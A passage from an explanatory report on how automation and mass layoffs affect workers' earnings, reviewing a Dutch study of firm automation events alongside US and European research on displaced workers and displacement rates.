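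A firm with average costs of 5 million euros that usually spends 20,000 euros a year on automation, or 0.4 percent of those costs, would need to spend 60,000 euros, or 1.2 percent, in one year to qualify. Both percentages use the same average costs, so the test is whether the firm spent three times its usual amount, after inflation, and a fall in its other costs cannot create an event. Very rapid growth might create one, since a firm that triples in size may well triple its automation spending, but the results were similar when the researchers used spending per worker instead.

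Of the 35,567 firms, 10,422 had at least one such year, and most of those had exactly one. Firms spent about 1,900 euros per worker on average in that year, compared with about 440 in the years around it. Bessen and colleagues explain that the spending comes in bursts because a firm that commissions custom software or reorganises its production cannot get its money back if it changes its mind, so it has reason to wait and then do a lot at once.

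The rule counts a large relative jump in spending as an automation event, even if the amount is small. A firm that normally spends 50 euros per worker has an event if it spends 150, which may not change anybody's job. Such small events would lower the average loss. The estimated losses grew somewhat when the researchers raised the threshold from twice the usual spending to four times, but the differences were not statistically significant.

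The omission of steady automation is a bigger gap. A firm that spends heavily on automation every year never has an event, so its workers are in neither the automating group nor the comparison group, and the study misses any displacement among them. The averages in the September 2019 version imply that firms without any event accounted for about 60 percent of all automation spending in the survey. Steady automation may well be gentler on workers, because a firm that changes a little each year can rely more on normal turnover to reduce its staff, but the Dutch results cannot confirm this.

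### The comparison with firms that automated later

Bessen and colleagues could only use automation events from 2003 to 2011, because they needed three years of records before each event and comparison firms that automated at least five years later but no later than 2016. That left 100,318 incumbent workers at 2,417 automating firms and 917,503 at 4,523 comparison firms. A firm could appear in both groups in different years. For example, a firm that automated in 2010 could serve as a comparison for one that automated in 2004.

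They matched each worker to others in the same sector and calendar year who had been in the same tenth of the pay distribution in each of the three previous years. Of the workers at automating firms, 98 percent had a match.

These findings depend on the exact year of automation being more or less accidental from the workers' point of view. One argument for this is that small differences in the expected payoff can shift the date of an investment by years. In earlier research on British textile mills, Bessen found that a 6 percent difference in the payoff was enough to make some firms switch from one type of spinning machine to another a decade later than others. The researchers also tried to predict the year of each Dutch firm's automation event from its size, pay, and the age, sex and length of service of its staff. Their predictions were only 4 to 5 percent better than guesswork.

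That test covers only what is in the records. If a firm automated because its managers expected to lose customers, its past figures might not show this, and some of its workers might have left anyway. The researchers could not rule this out, though they did check for several other kinds of upheaval. The losses barely changed when they dropped firms that had been through a takeover, split or restructuring, or when they matched firms on their earlier growth. The losses were somewhat smaller when they excluded firms where a newcomer had recently joined the top tenth of earners, which they took as a sign of new management. Some of the losses may therefore come from other changes that new managers make while automating.

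The study also includes only firms that were still in business four years after the event. If some firms automated and then failed, their workers' losses are missing from the results.

### What workers lost in each year

In the July 2020 version, the loss began at about 1 percent of a year's pay and grew by half a percentage point every year. The researchers also ran a placebo test, giving randomly chosen firms invented event dates and repeating the analysis 100 times. The last column shows how often chance produced an effect at least as large as the real one.

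| Year | Pay lost, as a share of annual pay before the event | Running total | Placebo trials with an effect as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the event) | 1% | 1% | 12 in 100 |
| 1 | 1.5% | 2.5% | 5 in 100 |
| 2 | 2% | 4.5% | 3 in 100 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 7% | 2 in 100 |
| 4 | 3% | 10% | 1 in 100 |

The total was about 4,000 euros per worker. Pay normally grew by 1.6 percent a year, so by year 4 the average incumbent had fallen behind by almost two years of normal pay growth. According to the September 2019 version, incumbents lost about 2 euros over five years for every euro their firm spent on automation in the year of the event. The true ratio is probably lower, because firms have other automation expenses that this entry does not include.

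The yearly loss was still growing when the measurements stopped, so the 10 percent lost over the first five years should not be read as the whole loss. If the loss had stayed at 3 percent a year for another five years, the total would have reached 25 percent of a year's pay. This design cannot show whether it did, because the comparison firms themselves begin to automate in year 5.

Departures also rose gradually. In the year of the automation event, the chance that a worker still at the firm would leave that year was about 2 percentage points higher at automating firms than at comparison firms, a gap that was not statistically significant. By year 4, the yearly chance of leaving was 12.5 percent at automating firms and 8.8 percent at comparison firms. Even then, about seven in ten of the people who left automating firms would probably have left without the automation.

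### Days without work, daily pay and benefits

Over the five years, incumbents at automating firms spent about 13 more days without a job than the comparison group, whose average was 82 days. That is an increase of 16 percent. (The July 2020 version puts it at 22 percent, which fits the 18 extra days reported in 2019.)

Bessen and colleagues found no clear fall in daily pay among workers who had jobs, and concluded that the lost income came largely from time out of work. They contrasted this with mass layoffs in the Netherlands, after which other researchers using the same records have found lasting wage losses.

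There is good evidence that automation did not cause wage scarring on the scale seen after mass layoffs, but weaker evidence that it caused none. Workers in the study earned an average of about 149 euros a day, so 13 lost days would have cost them about 1,900 euros, only about half of their 4,000-euro loss. A fall of about 1 percent in average daily pay would account for the rest, and a change that small is easy to miss. It could also hide large losses for some workers. If automation pushed out ten extra workers in every hundred, and each took a 10 percent pay cut in the next job, average pay across the whole group would fall by just 1 percent. However, when the researchers looked separately at workers who left and workers who stayed in 2019, they found only small, statistically insignificant effects on the daily pay of either group. There are other possible explanations for the gap. The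 people who spent time out of work may have earned more than average, and some became self-employed, so their new earnings were not in the data.

Benefits replaced about 600 of the 4,000 euros, or 15 percent, and all of the extra money came from unemployment insurance. That is surprisingly little given that Dutch unemployment insurance paid 75 percent of previous wages for two months and 70 percent after that, up to a ceiling. For most of the period, a worker could claim it for as long as 38 months. If insurance had covered all 13 days at 70 percent, workers would have received nearly 1,400 euros.

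The employment records do not include whether workers were dismissed or resigned, but the shortfall offers a clue. People who resign or retire normally cannot claim Dutch unemployment benefits, so the low payments suggest that many of the lost days were among people who had resigned, retired early or stopped looking for work. This is only a hint, since the benefit ceiling and delays in claiming would also reduce the payments.

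Some older workers retired early. After five years, 1.7 percent of the comparison group had done so, and automation raised that share by 0.3 percentage points. It also raised the share who became self-employed by 0.3 points, from 5.2 percent. More workers changed industry. In the September 2019 version, 30 percent of the comparison group had done so by year 4, and workers at automating firms were 5 percentage points more likely to have switched. They did not tend to end up at smaller or lower-paying firms.

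### Why the departures were gradual

The researchers proposed three reasons why workers left over several years, and thought that more than one might apply. First, it is expensive to dismiss someone on a permanent contract, and almost all incumbents had one because Dutch law limited temporary contracts to three years for most of the period. Second, new systems take time to install, so a firm may pay for one well before it changes anyone's work. Third, workers and their managers may take a while to discover whether the workers still suit their jobs.

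If contracts are the main cause of the delay, workers might leave much faster in the United States, where most employers can dismiss staff at short notice. Slow installation and slow learning would delay departures in any country.

Workers with less than three years at the firm were more likely to have temporary contracts, so they should have been the easiest to let go. If only dismissal costs kept firms from laying workers off, many of these recent hires should have left quickly. Bessen and colleagues found no significant rise in departures among them, and no loss of income. This does not settle the matter, because firms may have hired some of them with the new system in mind, or these workers may have adapted more easily because they had spent less time learning the old way of working. The researchers give the comparison less weight for the first reason.

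It is therefore unclear how much of the gradual pattern comes from automation and how much from Dutch employment law. The Dutch results are good evidence that automation can displace people slowly, but not that displacement has to be slow.

### How the results changed between versions

Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Reaction*, a record of the article in Boston University's online archive, give a loss of about 8 percent. That abstract appears to come from the first version, of early 2019. The estimate then went up and came partly down again:

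| Version | Loss over five years, as a share of one year's pay | Who lost most |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2019 | About 8% | Older workers and those with long service |
| September 2019 | 11% | Workers over 50, with no clear difference by pay or firm size |
| July 2020 | 10% | Older workers, lower-paid workers and those at small firms |
| Published article, 2025 | 9% | Older workers, middle-educated workers and those at small firms |

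The changes in the headline figure are not a cause for concern. In the July 2020 version, the margin of error for men, who made up about two-thirds of the sample, ran from roughly 2 to 13 percent of a year's pay over five years, and all four estimates are well inside that range. Because the range is so wide, the 9 percent in the published article is also less exact than it looks.

The finding about age appears in every version. Workers over 50 lost about 3 percent of their pay in each year after the event, or 15 percent of a year's pay in total, while workers in their forties lost about half as much. Older workers were no more likely than others to leave the automating firm, but those who left spent longer without a job.

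Firm size became more important over time. In July 2020 the yearly loss was about 1.2 percent at firms with 500 or more workers and 3.8 percent at those with fewer than 20. The pattern in between was uneven, with losses of about 0.8 percent at firms with 200 to 499 workers and about 4 percent at firms with 100 to 199. Departures rose most at the largest firms, so their former workers probably had better alternatives. The survey includes relatively few small firms, and the researchers thought the average loss would be somewhat higher if the survey represented them fully.

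The results on skill changed much more between versions of the study. BenefitsPRO, an insurance industry website, summed up the first version in the headline *Higher skilled workers more likely to leave when firms automate* (2019). Using each worker's pay relative to others of the same age as a stand-in for skill, the researchers reported by that September no evidence that less skilled workers fared worse. Ten months later, they listed lower-paid workers among those who lost most, although the difference between the lowest-paid and highest-paid quarters was smaller than its margin of error. In the published article, they instead single out people with a middling level of education.

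The effect of skill is hard to judge partly because the records do not include occupations, and in the 2019 and 2020 versions education was known for only a small group of workers, who were younger and better educated than average. By contrast, work by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found harm to Dutch workers with little education, according to *Automation Firm Size and Skill Groups*, a study of Portuguese firms. It is reasonable to rely on the Dutch study for the finding that older workers lose more, and to treat the question of skill as open.

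### Why computers did not have the same effect

Any large investment might disrupt a workplace, so the researchers repeated the analysis with spending on computers to see whether the effects of automation were different. Statistics Netherlands records computer spending in a separate survey, and the researchers had both kinds of data for 25,107 firms. They counted a computer event when a firm spent at least three times its usual amount per worker on computers.

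About 52 percent of these firms had at least one computer event, while 28 percent had at least one automation event. Firms spent around 2,500 euros per worker in the year of a computer event and about 400 in other years. Yet incumbents lost no significant amount of pay afterwards, and they were no more likely to leave or to be out of work. Firms often make both kinds of investment close together, so the researchers also looked at events that happened on their own. The estimated losses from automation were then slightly larger.

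This is some of the best evidence that the losses come from automation rather than from the disruption of a big project or whatever prompts a firm to spend heavily. It doesn't show that computers never displace anyone. The survey counts freely programmable equipment but not software, and many purchases were probably new machines for people who already worked at a screen. The accounts also don't separate technologies neatly, because custom software counts as an automation cost while the computer that runs it does not.

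A firm that subscribes to a standard generative AI service would probably record the fee as neither an automation cost nor a computer investment, since automation costs exclude licences for standard software and computer investment excludes all software. The data also stop in 2016, years before such services existed.

### Automating firms grew faster, but slowed around the event

Workers can lose their jobs at a firm that is growing. In the July 2020 version, employment grew about 2 percentage points a year faster at firms with an automation event than at firms without one, while average daily pay grew at the same rate in both groups. Over ten years, that gap would leave an automating firm with about 22 percent more workers than an otherwise identical firm that did not automate. In *Firm-Level Automation*, a short companion paper from 2020, Bessen, Goos and colleagues also found that revenue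 grew faster at automating firms, and that the results were similar inside and outside manufacturing.

Among automating firms alone, growth slowed around the time they automated, and staff numbers seemed to fall. The fall looked larger in manufacturing, but that estimate was less precise.

Both findings can be true. Suppose one firm's workforce grows by 4 percent a year, except for three years of no growth while it automates, and another's grows by 2 percent a year throughout. After ten years, the first firm's workforce has grown by 32 percent and the second's by 22 percent, but data from only the three years of automation would show no job growth at the first firm.

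Bessen emphasised the longer view in *How Automation Expands Opportunities for Human Labor* (2020), a podcast from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington. He said that most studies of individual firms and plants pointed to more jobs. He added that people may lose their jobs even without a net loss of employment, and that when Dutch firms automate, some workers leave while the firms hire others. His summary fairly describes the comparison between firms, but it leaves out the slowdown that he and his co-authors had found around the time a firm automates.

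Bessen and colleagues described both results as purely descriptive, and neither shows how automation affected the number of jobs. The faster growth may only mean that thriving firms are more likely to automate. Automation may not have caused the slowdown either, because firms choose when to automate. Some may do so just after a period of heavy hiring and others because they expect weaker sales, and in either case growth would have slowed anyway.

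## What mass layoffs and plant closings do to workers

Workers who have held a job for years and lose it in a mass layoff or plant closing usually earn much less for at least five or six years afterwards. Most of the loss comes from lower earnings in later jobs, and only a small part comes from unemployment. Since the early 1990s, economists have repeatedly found this in US records. They agree less about why the losses last. In one explanation, technology plays a large role in the losses even when new machines had nothing to do with the layoff.

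### The Pennsylvania study

The standard reference is *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), a study of Pennsylvania. It uses quarterly earnings from 1974 to 1986 for 5 percent of the state's workers, taken from the reports on which the state based employers' unemployment insurance taxes. It follows people born between 1930 and 1959 who had been at the same firm since 1974 or earlier, so those who left between 1980 and 1986 had at least six years' service.

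The records did not include reasons for leaving, so the researchers selected workers whose firms, in the year after the workers left, had at least 30 percent fewer employees than at their peak in the late 1970s. Many later researchers copied this 30 percent rule, although it may include a few workers who quit or were fired for poor work.

*Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (1993), a companion article that the three wrote for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, gives results for 6,435 displaced workers. They earned an average of $24,461 in 1979, in 1987 dollars. In the first year after leaving, they earned $9,676 less than expected, or about 40 percent of their 1979 pay. In the fifth year the shortfall was still $6,575, or 27 percent of their 1979 pay, and it had hardly narrowed since the third year.

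The expected earnings come from workers who kept their jobs. For people who left in the last quarter of 1981, the companion article compares average yearly earnings in 1974–79 with those in 1986:

(19,759 − 21,868) − (27,767 − 24,672) ≈ −5,200 dollars

Only about $2,100 of this was a fall in the workers' own earnings, and the rest was missed pay rises.

Workers' earnings began to fall below the expected level about three years before they left. By the last quarter before departure they were $1,000 below it, and temporary layoffs explained about half of the earlier shortfall. A researcher who used the final year at the old firm as the baseline would therefore have missed a good part of the loss.

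Jacobson and colleagues calculated that if the losses continued at about $6,000 a year until age 65, they would be worth roughly $80,000, or more than three years' pay, after giving less weight to losses further in the future. Unemployment could explain at most a quarter of that.

### How widely the Pennsylvania figures apply

Firms might have used the layoffs to get rid of workers whose pay would have stagnated anyway. The 1992 version of *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* checks for this by letting each worker's earnings follow an individual trend, and finds slightly larger losses.

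The comparison group is a bigger reason for caution. It consisted of people who stayed with one employer until the end of 1986, and nobody could have known in 1980 who they would be. Some of the displaced workers would have quit or lost their jobs later even without the mass layoff. The study therefore overstates their losses, because it compares them with people in secure jobs when their own jobs were uncertain.

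About a quarter of the long-serving workers who left never appeared in the state's earnings records again. The researchers excluded them, which probably also lowered the estimated losses. Counting them as earning nothing would have raised the estimate by about 15 percentage points. That would have overstated the losses, because some of these workers had moved to another state or started a business, but others were surely out of work.

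The headline figure also describes a minority of displaced workers. Jacobson and colleagues estimated that people with this much seniority made up about 18 percent of all those displaced in the United States from 1980 to 1986. The losses varied a good deal even within this group:

| Workers | Loss in first year, share of 1979 pay | Loss in fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| All displaced workers in the study | 40% | 27% |
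| Steel and other primary metals | 58% | 40% |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 43% | 29% |
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 18% | 3.5% |
| Firms with more than 5,000 employees | 42% | 36% |
| Displaced in Pittsburgh in 1982 | 50% | 34% |
| Displaced in Philadelphia in 1985 | 28% | 19% |

Age made little difference to long-run earnings losses. In the fifth year after leaving their firms, workers born in the 1930s lost 26 percent of their earnings and those born in the 1950s lost 32 percent. Workers who kept their jobs at the shrinking firms also lost earnings, about a fifth as much as those who left.

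The earnings of long-serving workers who left firms that were not shrinking fell by only about half as much, and recovered within three to five years. This group probably included many people who had quit, so their smaller losses don't show that a layoff is harmless when few others lose their jobs at the same time. For the same reason, an average over everyone who leaves a firm can hide the losses of those who were laid off.

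### Later studies and the effect of recessions

The losses in Pennsylvania were unusually large. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* (Couch and Placzek, 2010) used similar records from Connecticut and found losses of more than 30 percent at first and up to 15 percent six years later. In both states the losses fell mainly on people who claimed unemployment benefits, and an unusually high share of the Pennsylvania sample had claimed them.

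Timing also explains part of the difference. Pennsylvania's steel towns were in a deep slump in the early 1980s. In a later study of Connecticut, Couch compared people who lost their jobs in good and bad economic times between 1993 and 2004. Those with at least three years in a job who lost it during a recession still earned at least 20 percent less six years later, he told UConn Today, the University of Connecticut's news site.

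The best evidence on recessions covers the whole country. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow men aged 50 or younger who had spent at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees. A mass layoff meant that the firm shrank by 30 to 99 percent over two years and did not soon recover. (They excluded falls of more than 99 percent because a firm can seem to vanish when its identification number changes.)

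They added up the losses over 20 years and discounted them at 5 percent a year, so that a dollar lost after ten years counts as 61 cents. Men who lost their jobs when national unemployment was below 6 percent lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old pay. Those who lost their jobs when it was above 8 percent lost 2.8 years' pay. In an average year, displacement cost a man 12 percent of the present value of his future earnings.

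Recessions also displace more people. The share of these men who lost a job in a mass layoff rose from 1.9 percent in 1980 to 5.0 percent in 1983. If two and a half times as many workers are displaced and each loses twice as much, the total loss is five times as large.

These losses follow a severe and fairly uncommon kind of job loss. US employers laid off about 7 percent of their workers every quarter between 1990 and 2011, and Davis and von Wachter think many of those layoffs, perhaps most, caused little financial hardship.

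Besides losing earnings, displaced workers have worse health, and their children do less well at school, according to research that Davis and von Wachter review. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) matched the earnings records of Pennsylvania men with national death records up to 2006 and found that displaced men died at higher rates.

### Job loss in Europe

The most useful comparison across countries is a 2023 study by Antoine Bertheau and colleagues, who applied the same method to seven European countries. Displaced workers in Denmark and Sweden lost the least in earnings. Those in Italy, Spain and Portugal lost about three times as much, largely because fewer of them found another job, and France and Austria were in between. The size of the loss evidently depends on the local labour market as well as on the job the worker had.

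Anja Deelen, Marloes de Graaf-Zijl and Wiljan van den Berge published a study of displaced prime-age and older workers in the Netherlands in 2018. Van den Berge also worked with Bessen and colleagues on the study of automating firms. Both studies cover the Netherlands, so differences in national law are less likely to explain why clear wage losses followed mass layoffs but not automation.

### Why pay stays low

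Standard economic models of job search do not predict losses this large. The best model that Davis and von Wachter tested predicted less than a quarter of the loss found in the data. These models treat job loss mainly as a search for another job, so they leave out much of what a worker may lose with the old one.

One possibility is that the old employer paid well. Some firms pay everyone more than the same people would earn elsewhere, perhaps because of a union or because managers want to keep staff. Another possibility is that the worker's skills suited the old firm unusually well, or that other employers no longer want people to do that kind of work.

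Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, separated some of these causes using data from Washington State, where employers report hours as well as earnings. They followed 2,690 workers with at least six years' service who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 2008 and 2010, and compared them with 13,290 workers who stayed with one employer. After five years, the displaced workers earned 16 percent less. In the first year almost the whole loss came from working fewer hours, but by the fifth year about 70 percent of it came from lower hourly pay, which is wage scarring in the strict sense.

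They then divided the fall in hourly pay into three parts:

change in log wage = change in employer premium + change in match value + direct effect of displacement

The employer premium is the amount a firm pays all its workers above the going rate, which the researchers estimated from people who moved between firms. Match value is the extra pay that one worker gets at one employer because the two suit each other. The direct effect is everything else, including the loss of seniority and of skills built up at the firm, and any stigma from having lost a job.

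The loss of the employer's pay premium explained 17 percent of the fall in displaced workers' hourly pay. The lost value of the match between worker and employer explained about 57 percent, and the direct effect of displacement explained 26 percent. Seven in ten displaced workers moved to firms with the same or a higher premium but still took substantial pay cuts.

The loss of a generous employer is therefore a weak explanation in Washington. It may matter more elsewhere, since Bertheau and colleagues found that lost employer premiums explained a substantial part of the wage losses in all seven European countries they studied. The large share for match value shows that the old pairing of worker and firm was valuable, but it doesn't explain what made the pairing valuable or why the worker could not find another like it.

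The Pennsylvania results suggest that workers lost earnings both from leaving their old firm and from changing their type of work. Displaced manufacturing workers who found jobs in the same narrow industry still earned 17 percent less in the fifth year, so part of their earlier pay had depended on working for the old firm. Those who had to leave manufacturing earned 38 percent less. Some of that difference may reflect who managed to get another factory job, but it is large enough to suggest that many workers had skills for which demand had fallen.

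Jacobson and colleagues also found that displaced workers' pay did not grow unusually fast in their new jobs. If these workers had only needed to learn how a new firm worked, their pay should have risen quickly at first.

### Technological change inside ordinary layoffs

Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change in the worker's old occupation. They measured this change by the skills employers asked for, using data from nearly all online job advertisements in the United States.

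A bookkeeper might do her work well with an old accounting system and never be asked to use another. If her employer closes after losing its biggest customer, she may find that new bookkeeping jobs require software she has never used. She might then become a receptionist, a job she has the skills for but that pays less. Automation would be one reason she lost so much income, although it did not cause the closure.

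Braxton and Taska likewise found that workers who lacked the newly required skills moved to occupations that could still use the skills they had, but at lower pay. A summary of the research, *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, attributes this result to people leaving the occupations most exposed to technological change. *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*, by Christopher Huckfeldt, also distinguishes workers who change occupation after losing a job from those who stay in the same one, because their earnings recover very differently.

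The 45 percent is a share of lost earnings, so it does not mean that technology caused nearly half of all job losses. It may also be a poor guide to losses among workers who find another job in the same occupation. It cannot be added to the Washington percentages, because the same lost dollars could count both as a lost match and as technological change. This could happen, for example, if the bookkeeper's old job suited her partly because no other firm still used that accounting system.

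Job advertisements are an imperfect measure of technology too. Employers tend to ask for more skills in a recession, when they have plenty of applicants, so some of the new requirements could reflect a weak labour market. Even if the true share is well below 45 percent, technology does harm through layoffs that people would not usually call automation. Braxton and Taska suggest that retraining people while they are unemployed could help, and they returned to how to insure workers against such losses in *Technological Change and Insuring Job Loss* (2025).

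### How often US employers blamed automation

Until 2013 the US government asked employers why they had carried out large layoffs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Extended Mass Layoffs in 2012* (2013) gives the last full year of results. When at least 50 people claimed unemployment insurance against one private employer within five weeks, a state agency contacted the firm. If at least 50 workers had been off the job for more than 30 days, the agency recorded how many workers had been laid off and the economic reason for the layoff.

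In 2012 employers gave these reasons:

| Reason | Layoff events | Workers | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business demand, including completed contracts | 2,345 | 461,328 | 36.7% |
| Seasonal work and vacation periods | 2,217 | 402,445 | 32.0% |
| Employer refused to answer or did not know | 1,000 | 198,255 | 15.8% |
| Financial problems and cost-cutting | 418 | 85,946 | 6.8% |
| Reorganisation or change of ownership | 313 | 71,128 | 5.7% |
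| Automation or technological advances | 10 | 1,613 | 0.1% |
| All other reasons | 197 | 36,497 | 2.9% |

The figures for 2010 and 2011 were similar. From 2010 through 2012, employers attributed 27 of 20,343 large layoffs to automation. Those 27 included about one in every 975 workers who lost their jobs in large layoffs. Even if one leaves out seasonal layoffs, completed contracts and unknown reasons, automation accounts for only about half a percent of the remaining workers laid off in 2012.

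Employers may have given other reasons for some layoffs caused by automation. A firm that installs new software and dismisses a department could reasonably cite reorganisation or cost cutting. Employers gave those two reasons for laying off about 76,000 workers in 2012, 47 times as many as they attributed to automation. Even if automation had caused all of those layoffs, which is very unlikely, its share of the total would still have been only about 6 percent.

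That calculation does not cover less direct causes. When a printing plant closes because a rival with automated presses has undercut its prices, the owner will probably blame bankruptcy or a lack of orders, which is true but describes only what happened last. The interviewers had follow-up questions about whether the firm had moved work to another place or company, but none about whether it had moved work to machines. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also warned that some employers could not or would not give correct information.

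The threshold matters more than the wording of the answers, because a firm that let five people go every month, or stopped replacing those who quit, would never have received a call. Many of the layoffs that did count were temporary. In 2012, 57 percent of employers expected to recall at least some of the workers.

The series is good evidence that American employers rarely saw automation as the immediate cause of a large layoff in those years. But it is a poor measure of how many workers automation displaced, because it left out gradual losses and could not link a closure to a competitor's machines. Similar doubts apply to employers' statements since 2023 attributing layoffs to AI.

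The bureau ended the programme in 2013 because across-the-board federal spending cuts required it to save more than $30 million by that September. The United States therefore had no official count of mass layoffs broken down by reason when generative AI arrived.

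## How many workers each kind of loss displaces

In the first version of their Dutch study, Bessen and colleagues (2019) concluded that automation displaces far fewer workers than mass layoffs do, both at individual firms and in the workforce as a whole. They estimated that automation displaced about 0.77 percent of workers a year. The benchmark for comparison, about 4 percent a year, comes from *Displaced Workers in the United States and the Netherlands* (Abbring, van den Berg and colleagues, 2002), which studied workers who lost their jobs because their employers' business was bad.

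The conclusion about individual firms is well supported, but the one about the whole workforce is less certain because the 4 percent includes many people who did not lose their jobs in a mass layoff and some who may have lost them to automation.

### One automating firm and one mass layoff

The Dutch figures below come from different versions of the study, and the American ones from the research on Pennsylvania, Connecticut and Washington State.

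| | Automation event, Netherlands | Mass layoff, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who leave because of it | About 8.6% of incumbents | Usually 30% of staff or more, by definition |
| Speed | Spread over at least five years | Usually within a year or two |
| Earnings loss in first year | 1%, averaged over all incumbents | 40% in Pennsylvania and over 30% in Connecticut, among those who left |
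| Earnings loss in fifth year | 3% over all incumbents, 17% among those who left | 27% in Pennsylvania and 16% in Washington, among those who left |
| Rate of pay | No clear fall | Lasting fall, about 70% of the fifth-year loss in Washington |

The averages of 1 and 3 percent greatly understate the losses of the workers automation displaces, because they cover every incumbent at the automating firm, and most of those workers either stayed or would have left anyway. The American figures cover only people who left. In the first version of their paper, Bessen and colleagues also separately measured the loss for incumbents who had left automating firms. It was about 17 percent in the fifth year, close to the loss in Washington.

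The 17 percent is hard to interpret because the researchers compared these leavers with everyone in the comparison group, including workers who stayed at their firms. Leaving a job for any reason often means some time without pay, so part of the gap would exist without automation. But the figure could also be too low for the workers automation displaced, because many of the other leavers had probably moved to jobs they preferred, and their gains would reduce the average loss.

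Another way to estimate the loss is to assume that it fell entirely on the extra leavers, the 8.6 percent who would otherwise have stayed. None of the researchers made this calculation, and it combines figures from two versions of the study. A 3 percent loss across all incumbents then becomes

3 ÷ 0.086 ≈ 35 percent

of former pay for each extra leaver in the fifth year. The same division for time out of work turns an average of 4.5 extra days in that year into about 52 days, or 14 percent of the year. The lower figure fits better with the finding that the daily pay of leavers hardly changed. Even so, 14 percent is close to what displaced workers lost in Washington. Workers leave automating firms gradually, but the individuals who are displaced may lose nearly as much as some victims of mass layoffs.

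### How the researchers reached 0.77 percent

The estimate for the whole workforce multiplies two numbers. About 9 percent of workers in a given year were at a firm with an automation event, and about 8.6 percent of incumbents at such a firm left because of it within five years:

0.09 × 0.086 ≈ 0.0077

Departures over five years can give a yearly rate because another group of workers is affected each year. Suppose 9,000 of 100,000 workers are at firms that automate this year, and about 774 of them will leave as a result over five years, starting now. Next year, another 9,000 are at firms that automate, and some of them begin to leave too. After five years, five such groups are losing workers at once, and their departures add up to about 774 a year. This works only if the share of workers at automating firms stays about the same from year to year.

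The Dutch firms in the study employed about 5 million people. Automation would displace about 39,000 of them a year at a rate of 0.77 percent, whereas 4 percent would be 200,000.

In their January 2020 guide for policymakers, Bessen and colleagues instead give a figure of around 1 percent a year. They still start from 9 percent of workers but multiply it by 13 percent, which they say is somewhat higher than the true share of leavers.

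The increase probably comes from a change in how Bessen and colleagues measured departures. By September 2019, they were reporting the gap in workers' yearly risk of leaving, which grew from 2.1 percentage points in the year of the event to 3.6 in the fifth year. The 13 percent looks like the sum of five such gaps, which would overstate the number of people displaced because each yearly risk applies only to workers who have not already left.

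Suppose the risk of leaving each year is 9.2 percent at comparison firms and 11.7 percent at automating firms, which are simplified figures close to the real ones. The five yearly gaps add up to 12.5 points, but out of 1,000 incumbents, 617 would remain at a comparison firm after five years and 537 at an automating firm. That is a difference of 80 people, or 8 percent, which when applied to the 9 percent gives about 0.7 percent a year. The later data therefore seem to agree with the original estimate, and 0.77 percent is the better number to quote.

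The estimate could still be too low, because workers were still leaving automating firms at an unusually high rate when the measurements stopped. If the risks of leaving stayed at their fifth-year levels for another five years, the extra departures would total about 11 percent of incumbents after ten years, or about 1 percent a year.

### Why 9 percent is probably too high

The 9 percent figure covers only workers at surveyed firms, and the survey includes relatively few small firms. Firms with automation events tend to be larger than others. The counts in the September 2019 version imply that about 12,900 of some 240,000 annual returns, or 5.4 percent, showed a jump in automation spending. If events are rarer at small firms, a survey that included all small firms would find fewer than 9 percent of workers exposed.

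The calculation also treats everyone at an automating firm as an incumbent. In the July 2020 version of their paper, Bessen and colleagues report that incumbents made up 64 percent of the staff at an average firm. If automation displaced none of the newer workers, whose departures did not rise significantly, the yearly rate would be about 0.5 percent of all workers.

The study leaves out steady automation and firms that closed soon after an event. These omissions lower the estimate by an unknown amount, so it is unclear whether 0.77 percent is too high or too low overall.

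### What the 4 percent includes

Abbring and colleagues defined displacement as a permanent separation that an employer initiates because of adverse economic conditions. By this definition, a shop that lets one assistant go because sales are poor displaces a worker, just as a factory does when it closes. In their guide, Bessen and colleagues describe the comparison as one between automation and "mass layoffs and plant closures", which is too narrow because the 4 percent also includes smaller layoffs.

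The American estimate began with a household survey that implied a displacement rate of 3.1 percent a year from 1993 through 1995. People tend to forget older job losses, and the survey recorded only one loss per person. If the same number of workers had lost jobs every year, about 29.9 percent of those in the survey should have reported a loss in the latest year. In fact 47.5 percent did. The researchers scaled up the rate accordingly:

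3.1 × (47.5 ÷ 29.9) ≈ 4.9 percent

About one displaced worker in seven had gone straight to another job. Without them the rate was 4.2 percent.

For the Netherlands, Abbring and colleagues used the personnel records of about 2,000 firms a year from 1993 to 1996. They counted workers under 60 with at least a year's service whom the firm recorded as laid off. They also included people who left rapidly shrinking firms for another job, disability benefits or early retirement, since some probably left to avoid a layoff. The rate ranged from 3.5 to 7.2 percent a year, depending on how they defined a rapidly shrinking firm. They concluded that in both countries, between 3 and 4 percent of workers a year were displaced from jobs that had lasted more than a year and then spent some time unemployed.

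The Dutch rate may be too low, because the sample contained very few firms that closed. A cruder measure based on new claims for unemployment insurance rose from around 4 percent in 1970 to 11 percent in 1993. But that measure also counted people who had lost only some of their hours, and 1993 was a bad year for Dutch employment. The rate rises and falls with the economy, so a benchmark from the mid-1990s may not apply to the years after 2000.

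### Comparing workers with similar service

Incumbents, meaning workers with at least three years' service, are much less likely to be displaced than newcomers. In the United States, Abbring and colleagues put the yearly risk at 9.9 percent for people with one to two years in a job and about a quarter of that for people with ten years or more. The pattern in the Netherlands was very similar. A benchmark for incumbents should therefore be lower than one that includes people in their second year.

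The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts American workers displaced from jobs they had held for at least three years. It counted 3.3 million from 2023 through 2025, or 1.1 million a year. If between half and two-thirds of the roughly 164 million employed Americans have been in their jobs that long, 1.0 to 1.3 percent of these longer-term workers are displaced each year. Correcting for forgotten job losses by the same factor as in the 1990s would raise the rate to between 1.6 and 2.1 percent.

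On this rough comparison, automation displaced incumbent Dutch workers at one-third to three-quarters of the rate at which American employers displaced similar workers for all reasons. The figure in the original comparison was about one-fifth. The countries and periods differ, and US employers have laid off relatively few people lately, though the US count for 2023–2025 was 746,000 higher than for 2021–2023, an increase of almost 30 percent.

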